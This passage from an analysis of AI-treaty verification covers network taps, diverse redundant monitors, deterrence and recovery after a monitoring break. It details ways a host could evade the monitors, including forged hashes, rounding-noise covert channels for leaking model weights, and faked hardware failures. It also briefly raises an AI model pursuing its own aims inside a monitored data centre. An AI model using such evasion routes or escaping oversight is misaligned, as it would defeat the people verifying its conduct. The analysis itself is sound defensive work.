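This objection makes automatic replacement a mistake for a small device. Suppose reviewers expected a tap to have 0.1 flaws on average when they approved it. Two years later, the tap undergoes a joint search with the latest AI, which is good enough to find 80% of any flaws. If the search finds none, the expected number falls to 0.02, and the chance that the tap has no flaws rises from 90% to 98%. Replacing it with a new design that starts at 0.1 would make the system less secure. The 80% figure has to come from testing how many deliberately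 planted mistakes the search finds.

Each better AI model will probably find more flaws in a monitor that runs Linux, so the parties should replace it with one that runs less code as soon as they can. The treaty could set dates for deciding whether to replace a design, instead of dates for replacing it. The IAEA already accepts that it must reassess instruments periodically in case outside technology has made them unacceptably vulnerable. On each date, the parties would search the current design for flaws again and keep it only if they found nothing serious. They would need a successor ready in case they found a serious flaw.

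Each approval also gives both parties a veto, and a party that benefits from a flaw in the old design has a reason to veto its replacement. A host that can forge the old tap's hashes could keep finding faults with the new tap. If the treaty lets the old tap stay until both sides approve the new one, the host can keep the flawed tap in place by stalling. Requiring extra inspections during the delay would discourage the host from stalling, but might tempt the inspecting party to stall, since the inspections would get more of its people into the host's buildings.

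A safer rule would be to install a reserve design that both parties had already approved, with neither able to block the installation. That design would have been ageing since it was frozen, and the host might have studied it in the meantime. The parties would therefore have to include it in every joint search, even while its units were in storage.

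## Designing a system that survives the loss of some monitors

Suppose a treaty relies on 100 network taps, and each has a 2% chance of being under the host's control. If those chances are independent, the probability that the host controls none of them is 0.98^100, or about 13%. A designer should therefore assume that the host already controls some of the monitors and that inspectors don't know which, then work out what the host still can't do.

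### How evidence moves through Cankaya's system

In Cankaya's proposed system, a customer's question to an AI model enters the data centre over a tapped link, and the model's answer leaves over the same link. The tap hashes all the traffic in groups of packets, without identifying where the question starts or ends. It doesn't report the time, because the last digits of a timestamp could carry a hidden message. Instead, both parties record when each hash arrives. The host recomputes the hashes from its own copy of the traffic to check that the tap sent nothing else. It then stores the traffic with a manifest that lists which piece of work each run of hashes belongs to.

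Usually nothing more happens, but months later the inspecting party may pick those hashes at random for a check on isolated computers inside the host's facility. Cankaya wants at least three of these computers, built from different hardware and software: one that the host trusts, one that the inspecting party trusts and one that a third party trusts. Each computer receives the stored traffic, confirms that it matches the hashes, reassembles the question and answer, reruns the model to see whether it gives the same answer, and looks for breaches of the treaty. The computers then compare findings, and a result leaves the room only if they agree.

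Rerunning a large model takes fast AI chips, which are too complicated for anyone to trust fully. Cankaya would have a small trusted computer give the chips the question but withhold the answer that the host claims the model gave, so that a compromised chip can't fake a match.

If the host can't produce data that match a hash, it has failed the check outright. If the second run gives a different answer, the host may have misdescribed the work or there may have been a technical fault, so the parties have to investigate. They also have to investigate any disagreement among the three computers.

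Some information can escape even if every tap works. AI chips round numbers slightly differently depending on how the software divides the work, so a check may have to tolerate small differences in the answers. The host can hide a message in those differences. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that about 0.1 bits per token would leak this way. In the worst case, 200,000 chips producing 2,000 tokens a second each could leak 40 million bits a second, enough to smuggle out a one-terabyte model in under three days.

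Cankaya expects exact repetition to close this gap, if the host logs its hardware, its software and how many requests the chips processed together. A reader of Cankaya's online version objected that any unrepeatable component would spoil the match. The reader later accepted that answering questions could be made repeatable, but still thought training would be much harder. *Verifying AI Compute by Bounding Unexplained Information Exfiltration* describes a related design that measures how much information could leak. It checks how well a permitted computation predicts each piece of output, and counts whatever the computation can't predict as room for a hidden message.

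### What an attacker gains from one tap

A hostile inspecting party that took over a tap could read the host's traffic but would struggle to get the data out of the building, because the host checks everything the tap sends.

A host that controls a tap has a better chance of cheating undetected. If it has secretly trained a model, it can send the model out over the real link while making the tap hash harmless cover traffic. To pass a later check, the cover traffic must consist of genuine answers from a permitted model. The host must produce those answers before the tap sends the hash, because it can't change a hash that the inspecting party already holds. It also can't reuse old traffic without repeating hashes that the inspecting party has already received.

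The host therefore has to do both its declared work and its hidden work on the same chips. If the declared work fills 90% of the chips' time, only 10% is left for secret training. If the host declares less work, power meters may show that the chips are using more power than that work requires.

Cankaya suggests checking the chips' memory too. A probe would request a random piece of the data a server is supposed to hold and time the reply, because a server needs roughly 0.1 to 0.2 microseconds to read its own memory but one to two microseconds to fetch the data from another machine. The inspecting party could also fill the memory with random data and then test random parts of it, which would leave no room for a hidden model. He knows of no demonstration that a probe on the network can tell one server's memory from another's, so this layer is still speculative.

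None of this stops the model from leaving through the compromised tap. If each tap has only one hashing circuit, nothing else guards the link. Cankaya would ideally build each tap from several small devices that come from different supply chains, hash the same traffic and compare results. A host that controlled one of three devices would cause a mismatch with its first false hash. To avoid a mismatch, it would have to control all three and make them produce the same false hash. He also suggests that the taps sign a running summary of their earlier hashes, so that the host can't delete any on the way to the inspecting party without leaving a gap.

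### Six layers of verification

If one flaw defeats all the taps, the inspecting party needs evidence from other sources. Baker and colleagues describe six largely independent layers of verification and argue that each could verify compliance alone if states built it fully.

| Layer | What it can reveal | Relies on electronics at the host's site? | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security features in AI chips | What each chip ran | Yes | Suppliers that the inspecting party doesn't trust |
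| Network taps | Traffic that doesn't fit the declared work | Yes | Strongest versions need redesigned hardware beside the chips |
| Analog sensors | Computation missing from the host's account | Yes | Analysis probably needs a separate trusted cluster |
| Whistleblowers | Violations that staff know about | No | Depends on how many accomplices there are and how loyal they are |
| Staff interviews | Inconsistent accounts | No | Accomplices may lie convincingly |
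| National intelligence | Anything that spies or intercepted messages reveal | No, though agencies use electronics of their own | Other states can't easily check it |

The three personnel layers don't depend on monitors in the host's building and, unlike the electronic layers, need little preparation. But nobody knows how well they would work. Suppose each person who knows about a violation has a 1% chance per year of reporting it. If 200 people know, the chance that at least one reports it within a year is 87%. If 20 know, it is 18%. A host that used AI agents for most of the secret work would need fewer accomplices. These figures also assume that people decide independently, but frightened staff might all stay silent for the same reason.

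The electronic layers also share weaknesses. Taps and analog sensors may both send their data to the same trusted cluster for analysis, and a flaw in the cluster's software would then defeat both. Before counting layers, an assessor should trace each one from measurement to verdict and mark every component, supplier and person that appears in more than one.

### How shared weaknesses cancel the benefit of extra monitors

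Suppose a site has three monitors and the host has a 30% chance of secretly defeating each one. If the chances are independent, the host defeats all three with probability 0.3^3, or 2.7%. Adding a 10% chance of a common-cause failure, a single flaw or event that defeats every monitor at once, raises the probability to 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.027, or about 12%.

| Number of monitors | All defeated, no common cause | With a 1% common cause | With a 10% common cause |
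|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 31% | 37% |
| 2 | 9% | 10% | 18% |
| 3 | 2.7% | 3.7% | 12% |
| 5 | 0.2% | 1.2% | 10% |

If the chance of a common-cause failure is 10%, going from three monitors to five lowers the risk by only two percentage points, while cutting that chance to 1% lowers it by almost nine points without adding any monitors. The parties would therefore reduce the risk more by spending the money for a fourth and fifth monitor on a different chip supplier or a separate power supply for one of the first three.

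These figures assume that a single dissenting monitor is enough to start an investigation. If the parties required a majority, the host would need to defeat only two of the three monitors, which has a 22% chance even with no common cause of failure. But a majority vote produces far fewer false alarms. If each monitor raised a false alarm on 1% of days, acting on any dissent would lead to about 11 needless investigations a year, compared with about one every nine years under a majority vote. The cheaper and less intrusive the first stage of an investigation is, the easier it is to insist on the safer rule of investigating any dissent.

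Extra monitors also worry the host. If each monitor has a 2% chance of leaking the host's secrets, the chance that at least one of three will leak them is about 6%. The parties can justify the extra devices only if they control what information leaves each one.

### Do separate designs fail separately?

Engineers in aviation and nuclear power have relied for decades on N-version programming, in which separate teams each write their own version of a program and the system compares the outputs. The method assumes that the teams will make different mistakes. Knight and Leveson tested this assumption in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, using 27 programs that students at two American universities wrote from the same specification. Each program used radar data to decide whether to launch an anti-missile interceptor. The programs were 327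 to 1,004 lines long, about the size that a simple monitor's firmware might be.

Each program had to pass 200 tests before it entered the experiment. Knight and Leveson then ran all of the programs on a million random test cases. The programs were very reliable individually, and six never failed. But at least two failed together in 1,255 of the tests. If the programs had failed independently, their individual failure rates would have led to only about 127 such tests. In two tests, eight programs failed at once.

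The students made the same mistakes because some parts of the problem were hard for everyone. Four of them compared the cosines of two angles instead of the angles themselves, which gives wrong results in borderline cases when a computer rounds numbers. Others forgot one of the ways three points can lie on a line. Knight and Leveson didn't blame the specification, whose ambiguities an earlier experiment had already exposed.

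The result came from one small application, and Knight and Leveson concluded only that N-version programming may be less reliable than the theory predicts, not that it never works. The result still annoyed supporters of the method. In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson accused some of them of misrepresenting the work.

Butler and Finelli argue in a NASA paper, *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, that when a system must be extremely reliable, experiments can't justify assuming that its programs fail independently. To show with 95% confidence that two programs fail together less than once in a billion cases, testers would need to run about three billion tests without a joint failure.

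Treaty monitors would be harder to protect than the students' programs, which were tested on random inputs, because the host chooses the inputs a monitor receives. About one in 800 of the random inputs made at least two programs fail. A host that found an input like that could send it whenever it liked.

Comparing outputs gives some protection, because two devices that fail in different ways will produce different outputs. The worst case is a mistake that makes both produce the same wrong output. For example, if the specification doesn't cover overlong packets, two teams may both build taps that leave these packets out of the hash but still forward them. The taps' hashes would then match, even though both omit the data the host hid in those packets. Reviewers should look for such gaps in the specification before anyone builds the second design.

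Some shared causes of failure have nothing to do with programming. Knight and Leveson mention an aircraft that crashed because one mode of vibration affected all three parts of a triply redundant system. Three taps could fail together because they share a power supply, a model of transceiver or a guard who takes bribes.

### Whether AI makes diversity less useful

Diverse designs used to protect a system partly because experts were scarce, and a state attacking three unrelated designs needed people who understood each one. AI weakens that protection for firmware. Forescout's search of ten network stacks cost so little that searching three designs is unlikely to strain a state's budget.

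AI also makes the outcomes less independent, even if the designs share no flaw. Suppose there is an even chance that the host's AI is strong enough to break each design with probability 55%, and otherwise it breaks each with probability 5%. Each design's overall chance of being broken is still 30%. But the chance that the host breaks all three is now 8.3%, about three times what it would be if the outcomes were independent, because a host that breaks one design is more likely to break the others too.

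Using three exploits at once is still harder than finding them. All three must work at the same time, and the devices must then report the same false data. If each exploit independently works 90% of the time, all three work together 73% of the time, and any other outcome may set off an investigation. AI also helps less with attacks that need laboratory measurements, because the host has to repeat the measurements for every kind of chip.

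Cheap programming helps defenders too. The Shape of Code blog post *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026) reports that language models have cut the cost of software so much that people have begun to experiment with writing many versions of a program from one specification. If the same model writes every version, their mistakes may overlap heavily. Each version should therefore come from a different model and a different team, and the parties should test the set as Knight and Leveson did, by counting how often versions fail together. Two governments still have to examine every version, and examining one costs far more than writing it.

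Diverse hardware has had little testing. Cankaya cites SAFER PATH, a research design that runs a program on several untrusted processors. The design calls for physically different processors, but its prototype used 30 identical cores on one chip.

Using different designs still makes sense on balance, but an assessor shouldn't multiply their individual risks as if they were independent. The best complement to a tap is probably something an attacker can't defeat with the same skills, such as a power sensor, a jointly guarded door or a whistleblower programme.

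### Deterring a host that fears being caught

A system with weaknesses can still prevent cheating if the host is afraid to exploit them. Aumann and Lindell's *Security Against Covert Adversaries* formalizes this idea with a deterrence factor, ε. The probability that the honest parties catch a cheater must be at least ε times the probability that the cheater succeeds. In the basic protocol, one party prepares two encrypted copies of a computation and the other opens and inspects one at random, which gives ε = 1/2. With ten copies, ε is 9/10.

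Cankaya's condition for deterrence is that the chance of detection multiplied by the loss from being caught exceeds the expected gain. With a 5% chance of detection, a host that is caught must lose more than 20 times what it hopes to gain. That is plausible for a minor violation but doubtful for one that could give a state a lasting military advantage.

A host is more likely to be caught if it has to cheat repeatedly. If each attempt carries an independent 5% risk of exposure, a host that forges records every day for two months has about a 95% chance of being caught (1 − 0.95^60), compared with 5% for a host that only needs to send one short message. A treaty should therefore concentrate on violations that take many steps, such as training a large model, and expect deterrence to work less well against those that take only one.

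Detection also has to come in time. With a 5% chance of detection per attempt and one attempt a week, the average wait is 20 weeks, and the host may have finished training by then.

### Secret rehearsal

The 95% figure depends on the 60 risks being independent, and a host that practises on its own copies of the monitors can make them much less so. Suppose the 5% reflects uncertainty about whether an exploit leaves a visible trace. The inspecting party would catch the first attempt if it does and none of the 60 if it doesn't, so the total risk of being caught is 5% however often the host cheats. A host that rehearsed the attack would also learn beforehand whether it leaves a trace.

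The host can practise breaking a tap, but practice won't reveal which of last month's hashes the inspecting party will pick next year, because that choice hasn't been made yet. The same is true of a random visit to exchange a unit. Designers should therefore get as much of the detection probability as they can from random choices made after the host has committed itself.

Aumann and Lindell noticed that if honest parties rely on a fixed method of spotting suspicious messages, a cheater who knows the method can work around it. Cankaya's plan to recheck old records with newer software partly addresses this problem, but it would not expose a perfect cover story.

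Cankaya also hopes to replace the room of trusted computers with zero-knowledge proofs, which would let the host prove mathematically, without revealing the data, that it ran a permitted computation. He estimates that 100 of a data centre's 200,000 chips could produce about 11,000 proofs a day for a model of modest size. If no proof failed that day, there would be 95% confidence that at most 0.028% of requests broke the rules. At 17 billion requests a day, that is still up to almost five million requests. The proofs also apply only to the traffic that the taps recorded, so they wouldn't expose a tap that had hashed convincing cover traffic.

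Deterrence has no effect on an attacker that doesn't mind being caught. A host that has decided to leave the treaty next month may take risks it would once have avoided. A reader of Cankaya's draft raised the case of an AI model pursuing its own aims inside a monitored data centre, and doubted that fear of later punishment would restrain it.

### Anomalies excused as malfunctions

Detection deters only if the inspecting party acts on it. A host whose hash doesn't match can blame a malfunction. If the inspecting party accepts that excuse nine times in ten, a 5% chance of detection per attempt becomes a 0.5% chance of being detected and held responsible. Over 60 attempts, the chance of that happening at least once falls from 95% to 26%.

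Cankaya's draft proposes AI agents to judge whether a computation broke the rules, and such agents will raise false alarms. One reader thought this was the draft's weakest point, because the host can keep its cheating within the normal level of noise while the inspecting party gets used to dismissing alarms. The reader added that a procedure for handling alarms can't fix this, since the rate of false alarms limits what any procedure could prove. This is a strong objection, though it applies more to vague questions, such as the purpose of a computation, than to clear ones, such as whether a file matches a hash.

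The host could hide fake failures among the many real ones. Using Meta's records from training Llama 3, Cankaya and colleagues estimate that a cluster of 200,000 chips would have about 96 unexpected hardware failures a day. By faking failures at chosen moments, the host could send up to 13 bits each time, or roughly a thousand bits a day. That is far too slow for sending out a model, but the host could also use fake failures to explain missing records.

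Statistics can expose some faked failures. The daily count would vary by about √96, or ten, so five fake failures wouldn't stand out on any one day. After 30 days there would be 150 of them against a normal variation of about 54, which would look suspicious. A host that faked only one a day could continue for more than two years before the excess reached three times the normal variation. It could also fake failures from the first day to inflate the inspecting party's estimate of the normal rate, much as Kimpson corrupted the reference recording for his power sensor.

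Aumann and Lindell require a protocol to be "detection accurate", meaning that it practically never accuses an honest party. Otherwise, a party caught cheating could blame the protocol. They also think a crashed computer is a poor excuse for stopping partway through, because a party can save its inputs and incoming messages to disk before it replies, then restart and continue from the same point. They offer a stricter version in which an honest crash never counts as cheating, but warn that it may be too inefficient.

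A treaty can remove excuses in the same way. It could require the host to keep three copies of its records in separate places. If each copy had an independent 0.1% chance of being lost, the chance of losing all three by accident would be one in a billion, so the host could no longer credibly blame a disk failure. A tap could keep each group of packets in memory until it had sent the group's hash, and hold back the traffic if it crashed.

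Some anomalies will remain unexplained, and the parties could agree on how many to tolerate each year before starting a full investigation. If honest operation produced an average of two unexplained anomalies a year, it would exceed a limit of five in about 2% of years, wrongly triggering an investigation. A cheating host could still hide about three incidents a year under that limit, so the limit should apply only to kinds of anomaly too small to matter individually.

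### What to do after a confirmed break

If a laboratory dismantles a tap after a random exchange and finds that somebody has altered its firmware, the parties should first isolate every other unit of the same design without leaving the links unmonitored. They could install spare taps of a different design, or block the traffic until those arrive. Inspectors should copy each suspect unit's memory before switching it off, because cutting the power erases some evidence.

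There is little time to restore monitoring. Cankaya and colleagues based their failure estimate on a 54-day period of training by Meta on 16,384 chips, which came to about 21 million chip-hours. A data centre with 100,000 similar chips could do the same amount of computing in about nine days. Three months without monitoring may be tolerable for a spent-fuel pool, but it would be long enough to train several models at a large AI data centre.

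The inspecting party then has to decide which of its old data still count. It can keep hashes it received before the break, since the host can't change them, but it may not know when the break happened. If the host altered one unit by hand, that unit's data are in doubt from its last inspection onward. If the host used a flaw it could reach through the network, data are in doubt from the day the flawed firmware entered service.

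| Evidence | Does it still count? |
|---|---|
| Hashes from before the flawed firmware was in service | Yes |
| Hashes that a tap of a different design also produced | Yes, unless both designs share the flaw |
| Hashes from the flawed tap alone, with data that pass a new check | Partly. The recorded work was real, but other traffic may be missing |
| Hashes from the flawed tap alone, without the data | No |
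| Power readings, interviews and intelligence from the same period | Yes, with their usual uncertainty |

Continuity of knowledge is hard to regain once it is lost, as the IAEA found in Iran. In February 2021 Iran stopped applying the additional monitoring it had accepted under the 2015 nuclear deal. The agency's cameras went on recording, but Iran kept the recordings. That June, sabotage at a centrifuge-parts workshop in Karaj destroyed one of the agency's four cameras there and badly damaged another. Iran then removed all four, and the destroyed camera's recordings were never found. Iranian officials suspected that the saboteurs had used the cameras, which the IAEA firmly denied. The agency had to let Iranian security officials examine a sample camera before it could install replacements in December.

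In June 2022 Iran removed 27 more cameras from several sites. Rafael Grossi, the IAEA's director general, warned that the agency had three or four weeks before the damage to its knowledge became irreparable. By 2025 the agency was telling its board that it had lost continuity of knowledge about Iran's production and stock of centrifuges and could not restore it. New cameras could have recorded what happened from then on, but not how many centrifuges Iran had made in the meantime or where they had gone.

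The Iranian cameras were lost openly, so the agency at least knew when the gap began. If someone secretly compromised a monitor, the inspecting party wouldn't know even that. How much it can recover depends largely on what it was monitoring. Inspectors can measure spent fuel again because it is heavy, radioactive and usually still in the pool. Centrifuge parts are easier to move and hide, and a trained AI model is easier still, since it fits on a few disks and anyone who has it can copy it.

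After a break in monitoring at an AI data centre, the parties could establish a new starting point by counting the chips, checking the stored models and wiping the memory. Cankaya estimates that wiping a group of servers would take tens of minutes for the working memory and several hours for the disks. This would remove a secretly trained model from the building but not a copy that had already left. The inspecting party would need extra inspections, including at the host's other data centres, to look for signs that such a copy was in use. The treaty should grant these inspections automatically, because if the parties had to negotiate them after the break, the host could delay them while it hid the evidence.

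The parties also have to decide who was responsible. Altered firmware doesn't show who altered it. The host might have installed it to forge records, a third state to wreck the treaty, or the inspecting party to create a pretext for more inspections. Forged hashes that concealed a real training run would point strongly to the host, but malware that never changed a record would be much more ambiguous.

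Cankaya wants an agreed procedure that moves through stages of disclosure and always ends by attributing the problem to technical error or malice, but he leaves its details open. Investigators may not be able to determine the cause in every case. A third verdict of "unresolved", with a deadline for reaching it, would stop either party from prolonging an investigation for years. This verdict should lead to the same extra inspections as a finding of malice, but without an accusation or penalties. An honest host could then accept the inspections without admitting guilt, and a cheating host would gain little from confusing the investigators.

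Both parties also need evidence that will convince other governments. *Calling Out Cheaters* extends Aumann and Lindell's model so that an honest party that detects cheating receives a certificate it can show to outsiders. A network tap could support similar evidence. If the host signed for every batch of hashes when it received its own copy, it couldn't claim later that the inspecting party had invented them. A signed hash with no matching data would then prove that the host had failed to keep its records. Any government could check this without seeing what the records contained.
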